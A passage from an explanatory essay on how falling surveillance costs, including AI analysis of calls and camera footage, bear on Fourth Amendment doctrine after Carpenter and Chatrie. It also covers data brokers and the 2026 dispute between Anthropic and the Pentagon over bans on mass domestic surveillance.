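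The study also shows that a legal limit can be much weaker than a practical one. Agencies got no evidence when they could not afford to follow someone, but they may still be able to use what they find after wrongly skipping a warrant. Under the good-faith exception, courts admit evidence from an unconstitutional search if officers reasonably relied on a warrant, a statute or earlier law. In 144 of the 399 decisions that substantively applied *Carpenter*, courts relied on this exception without deciding whether there had been a search.

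### *Chatrie v. United States*

*Carpenter* left open whether obtaining less than seven days of phone records is a search. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Chatrie* to reject the government's argument that two hours was too short to count as one. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

Under the warrant, Google first supplied anonymous data for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period. Officers then chose nine of them and received two hours of movements for each, including movements beyond the 150-metre radius. Finally, they obtained the names of three. Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could indicate which floor of a building the phone was on.

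Kagan referred to cost and effort when she compared Location History with the cell-site records in *Carpenter*. She wrote that cell-site records let police reconstruct anyone's past movements "easily and cheaply", and that Location History let them do the same for any area "with no real effort". Officials of an earlier age could not have watched every place where a crime might later occur. The majority did not calculate what any method cost or ask how much cheaper the new one was, but it reached the result on phones that Bankston and Soltani wanted in 2014.

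The majority's reason for protecting even short periods fits less well with a numerical rule. Kagan wrote that the Court had never understood the Fourth Amendment to apply only once an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who barely opens a front door and sees only a rug has still conducted a search, and the recordings in *Katz* lasted 18 minutes. Limiting requests to short periods also restrains police less when they can choose, with hindsight, which hours they want from a complete record. In a footnote, the majority asked what would happen if the limit were six hours and an officer requested the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

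That footnote is a strong objection to a version of the tenfold rule under which GPS tracking becomes a search only after about 21 hours. Kagan insisted that surveillance must either be a search from the start or not be one at all, regardless of what it finds. The rule would meet that requirement if it were applied to a technique as a whole.

The Court's approach also requires some thresholds. The majority preserved *Knotts* but confined it to the "rudimentary technology" of the beeper and to public roads. Judges will still have to decide whether a new device is more like a beeper or a phone, and comparing costs could help them. *Privacy Nicks* blames the law for ignoring small encroachments. That criticism supports the majority's refusal to exempt a few hours of tracking, but it also gives reason to be wary of any cut-off that leaves cheaper versions of an old technique unregulated.

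Alito's dissent discusses cost most directly. He listed "costliness" among nine features, including precision and intrusiveness, that the Court had considered in earlier technology cases. Alito thought the majority had discarded most of these considerations. He complained that all that now matters is whether a procedure lets police obtain location information easily with technology that did not exist in "an earlier age". That test is close to Bankston and Soltani's principle, but without a numerical threshold.

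No other justice joined that part of his opinion. Alito also thought two hours of tracking "surely" too limited to raise the concerns in *Carpenter*, using the same word that Scalia had objected to in *Jones*. His better argument was that if location is protected because police can now obtain it easily, it is hard to see why the rule should stop there. Shopping histories, internet searches and payment records can reveal as much as location does, and police once had no easy way to obtain them either. Supporters of the cost argument might welcome extending the rule to those records, but the majority confined its holding to phone location and did not overrule the older decision on bank records.

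Gorsuch reached the same result as the majority without relying on cost. He treated the Location History as Chatrie's own property, because Google called it the user's information in its terms and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. None of the five opinions cites "Tiny Constables", and no court decision adopting the tenfold rule was found.

### Licence-plate cameras

It is unclear whether the reasoning in *Chatrie* extends beyond phones to networks of licence-plate cameras. The cameras record the plate, time and place of passing cars, so police can later look up where a car has been without having chosen a suspect in advance, as they can with phone records. But the cameras cover only the roads where they are installed, and the majority distinguished *Knotts* partly because people also carry phones into private places. Gorsuch's property approach does little to help drivers, since they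 do not own the photographs.

A single camera sighting of a car gives police no more information than an officer at the kerb could have written down, but thousands of sightings can reveal much of what a month of GPS tracking revealed in *Jones*. A court that refuses to draw lines based on quantity would struggle to treat the two differently. The tenfold rule would count both as searches, because a database query costs almost nothing compared with posting officers at every junction. Police would then usually need a warrant even to check whether one camera had recorded one stolen car.

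## Schneier's argument that AI removes the cost of understanding

Bankston and Soltani did not count the cost of reviewing records, which for conversations can be far higher than the cost of recording them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard and the University of Toronto, argues that AI is removing the cost of review.

Schneier knew Bankston and Soltani's work. They thank him for feedback in their essay, and in January 2014 he publicised it in a blog post, *The Changing Cost of Surveillance* (2014), that quotes Soltani's summary without comment. His 2015 book *Data and Goliath* compares the monthly cost of following a suspect with the cost of tracking devices and phone-company records, much as their essay does. But he didn't mention them when he set out his argument about AI in the online magazine Slate in December 2023, in an essay titled *AI and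 Mass Spying* on his blog. He doesn't cite them in *AI and Spying*, a footnoted version for a law journal, either. That version cites a 2020 article by Gregory Brazeal for the point that the need for human labour once limited mass spying.

### Surveillance and spying

Schneier distinguishes spying from surveillance using the example of a private detective. A detective hired to spy on you bugs your home or taps your phone and reports what you said, while one hired to put you under surveillance reports where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought. Surveillance used to require someone to follow you around. Phones, bank cards and apps now record most of the same facts automatically, and companies keep the records because storage is cheap.

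Spying did not become cheap in the same way. A recorder can run unattended, but listening to an hour of conversation takes about an hour, and the listener has to know enough to notice what matters. Governments can use spyware to break into a phone, but someone still has to sort through the conversations. Keyword filters helped only a little. Schneier describes Chinese censorship of particular words and phrases as coarse and easy to bypass. At the wage Bankston and Soltani used, paying an agent to listen to two hours of a suspect's calls every day for 28 days would cost $2,800, more than eleven times the price of tracking the suspect's car by GPS.

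AI changes this because language models can summarise an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. Schneier conceded in 2023 that the technology missed important things and got others wrong, but he argued that people do too, and that an agency can make a million copies of the software but not of a trained analyst.

Once a model has processed everyone's conversations, an agency can also start with a question and find the people afterwards, rather than start with a suspect and listen to their calls. Schneier's examples include listing everyone who discussed a topic in the past month, checking whether someone told a person to act as they did, and finding everyone who plans to attend a political protest. An agency could map an organisation by looking for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then tracing how those people pass them on. Police could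 already search location records without naming a suspect, as they did in *Chatrie*, but those records cover only movements.

People can now ask the same kind of question of video. In a post of 30 June in his *June 2026 Archives*, Schneier quotes a Financial Times article on new tools for searching footage. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, but the new ones let an officer type a description in ordinary language, such as two men exchanging a bag or a recently repainted vehicle. A European official whose country uses the technology said it could look for "behaviour, not objects". An unnamed official's enthusiasm is poor evidence of the searches' accuracy, and the passage gives no error rate.

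If the tools work as described, they blur the distinction Schneier drew in 2023 between surveillance and spying. Street footage is surveillance data, a record of who was where, but working out what two people were doing with a bag takes the kind of understanding he associated with spying. AI therefore makes ordinary surveillance records more revealing too, and the law protects many of those records less than it protects conversations.

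### The price of watching every camera

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated what it would cost to have AI watch every security camera in the United States. Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, assumes 100 million cameras and a model that examines one frame from each every ten seconds. Each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the small units into which a model divides text and images, and an open-source model costs ten cents per million tokens of input. The sum is:

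3,153,600 frames a year × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens = $315 per camera

$315 × 100 million cameras = $31.5 billion a year

Patel rounds this to $30 billion. It comes to 3.6 cents per camera per hour, while an FBI agent costs $50 an hour in Bankston and Soltani's model, nearly 1,400 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because one person can watch several screens. But even if one person watched 139 cameras at once, the AI model would still cost only about a tenth as much per camera.

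Patel's estimate assumes one frame every ten seconds, which would miss some events. Between frames, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 440 feet and could pass a camera unseen, and two people could hand over a bag. Examining one frame a second would catch more but cost $315 billion a year. The estimate includes the cost of the model's input but not of the descriptions it produces. It also omits the cost of getting access to cameras with many different owners, and of moving or storing 315 trillion images a year.

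Identifying a man described as wearing a blue coat also takes face recognition and a database of names, which some governments have. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, describe how a system in Beijing recognised Lao Duan, who had failed to repay his loans, at a major junction. It displayed his face, name and citizen number on an electronic billboard, with a message that he was untrustworthy.

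Checking false alarms could cost more than running the model. At Patel's rate, the system would process 864 billion frames a day. If it wrongly flagged one frame in a million, it would produce 864,000 false alarms a day. If an agent spent five minutes checking each one, that would cost $1.3 billion a year. With one false alarm per 10,000 frames, checking them would cost about $131 billion a year, four times as much as running the model. An agency could save that money by ignoring most alarms or acting on them unchecked, but it would then miss real crimes or pursue innocent people.

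These problems make a single national system much harder to build than one would expect from Patel's figure. They matter less to a city that already has 1,000 connected cameras. The city could process their video for about $315,000 a year, less than the cost of three FBI agents, and pay people to check only the kinds of alarm it cared about.

Patel also expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold every year, which would bring the national bill down to $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. This is the least certain part of the estimate. The trend may not continue, and even if it does, network connections and human checkers would not get cheaper at the same rate. The city's bill is small even if prices stop falling.

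The saving is larger for conversations. The 56 hours of phone calls that cost $2,800 to hear would contain roughly 500,000 words, and at Patel's price a model could read them for about seven cents, plus the cost of transcription. But if an agent spent eight hours checking the model's summary against the recordings, the total would rise to about $400, a seventh of the old cost, which would not meet the tenfold rule. Much of the saving therefore depends on how much of the output agencies are willing to trust without checking.

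Researchers have tested how well models do some of this work. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues had language models infer facts about Reddit users from their comments, such as where they lived and what they earned. The best model usually agreed with human annotators, at about a hundredth of the cost, and models have improved greatly since then. In 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to match pseudonymous accounts to real people, a job that can take an investigator hours. Their system identified many of the accounts with few false matches. Researchers can score such a test only on people whose identities they can confirm, so people who hide more carefully may be harder to find. Both groups used text that was already public.

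### Data that agencies already hold or can buy

American law already restricts the bugs and phone taps in Schneier's example, through *Katz* and federal wiretap law, which generally requires a court order. A cheaper way to understand calls is of little use to police who are not allowed to record them. AI matters more for information the government holds lawfully or can get without asking a judge. The Argument, an online magazine, makes this point about the surveillance programmes that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. They become more powerful without any new collection because the government can analyse the results better.

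Patel overstates the law when he writes that people have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with a bank, phone carrier, internet provider or email provider. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* protect phone location records, and a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of emails. The third-party doctrine still applies to bank records.

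Government agencies can also buy data, including some kinds that they would need a warrant to demand. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to data brokers, which sell the data to advertisers, agencies and other customers. Agencies argue that a purchase differs from the compulsory disclosure in *Carpenter*, because the seller is willing and anyone else could buy the same data. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for such purchases. Critics reply that the records reveal just as much about a person however the agency gets them, and that few users of a weather app expect to be sharing their movements with the government. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but it did not become law.

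Brokers sell records in bulk, so the cost per person is tiny, and buying someone's location history would easily count as a search under the tenfold rule. But the number of analysts an agency had still limited what it could do with the records. Ordinary software could plot a phone's movements, but an analyst had to work out what the movements meant and connect them with the owner's purchases, posts and friends. In Surden's terms, the shortage of analysts was a latent structural constraint, and AI weakens it without any change in the law.

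Cheap analysis also gives companies and governments a reason to collect more data. Google once planned to use the contents of Gmail messages to choose advertisements but later stopped. Schneier thinks this was almost certainly because the keywords it extracted were of so little use, and he expects better analysis to make such data worth having again. The Argument quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applying the same logic to governments. Broad collection would once have produced more information than anyone could sort through, he wrote, but with AI "it could all be transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated".

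Lawyers disagree about whether the intrusion happens when a machine processes someone's data or only when a person looks at it. Judge Posner, who wrote the 2007 ruling on GPS tracking, argued in a 2005 newspaper article that a computer can't invade privacy because it isn't sentient. He thought machine sifting protects people because it keeps intelligence officers from seeing most private data. Under a 1982 regulation, the Pentagon treated electronic data as collected only after someone had processed it into intelligible form, but under a 2016 manual it counts information as collected as soon as an intelligence unit receives it.

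Posner had in mind software that searched for names, addresses and phone numbers and left everything else unread. An officer with a language model can learn what people said by asking for a summary, so having no human read the original protects them much less. The 2016 definition establishes when collection happens, but not whether having a model read everything afterwards is a further intrusion. Fourth Amendment cases have dealt mostly with how the government obtains information, and much less with what it does with that information.

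Schneier and Penney give a reason to object to surveillance even if no officer ever looks at the data. People censor themselves and conform when they believe that a system is monitoring them. Schneier and Penney point out that same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana gained acceptance partly because a counterculture could experiment with them while they were still illegal. Their argument is historical, and they do not measure how much AI adds to the effect.

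### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the limits of existing law became part of a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Defense Department. Anthropic had agreed to a $200 million partnership with the department in 2025. The department later asked to renegotiate so that it could use the models for all lawful purposes. According to a Hoover Institution discussion of the talks, Anthropic dropped many of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on using the models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

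Anthropic said that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights and that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon replied that the restriction was unnecessary because mass surveillance was already illegal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also argued that Anthropic's limits could compromise military operations.

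The disagreement over surveillance is about what "lawful" covers. If an agency can legally buy data on millions of Americans without a warrant, it may also be lawful to have a model build a profile of each of them. Many people would call that mass surveillance, but a promise to obey the law would not rule it out. Patel adds that officials can stretch the law itself. The National Security Agency once used a statute covering records "relevant" to an investigation to justify collecting phone records in bulk from across the country.

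Patel nevertheless thinks the Pentagon would have been right to refuse Anthropic's terms. He compares them to a contract that let Elon Musk cut off the military's access to Starlink, his satellite internet service, if he decided that Congress had not authorised a war. No military could safely depend on such a supplier. Patel objects to what the government did next, which went well beyond switching to another supplier.

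When the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Sanders and Schneier say the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. He used two statutes, which led to separate court cases with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. Lin thought the department's continued pursuit of a contract with Anthropic immediately after the designation was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

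In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Neither case will decide whether the government may use AI to analyse Americans' data in bulk.

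Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* that the public should not rely on either side. Apart from the government's threats, they saw an ordinary disagreement between buyer and seller. They found Amodei's stance admirable but called it "primarily posturing", and noted that a reputation for ethics helps to sell AI. They also doubted that one company's refusal could restrain the government for long. OpenAI reached an agreement with the administration within hours of Trump's order, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to uphold the same safety principles. The Pentagon had also already deployed dozens of open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so it could run them without the developer's permission for each use.

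Patel expects such models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028. He still values Anthropic's refusal because it helps establish a norm against this use of AI. Sanders and Schneier want Congress to restrict the military activities themselves and strengthen the legal protections around government procurement. A company can abandon its terms of use, and competitors can offer different ones.

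In 2023 Schneier doubted that such laws would come, since the United States had done nothing to limit mass surveillance and he saw no reason to expect it to treat spying differently. He and Penney now propose bans on facial recognition, limits on how much data companies and governments may gather and keep, and rules against the most invasive uses of AI. Limits on keeping data would constrain even an agency that ran its own model, because it could not analyse records that no longer existed. Rules on use would be harder to enforce, since an agency can analyse data it already holds without anyone outside knowing.
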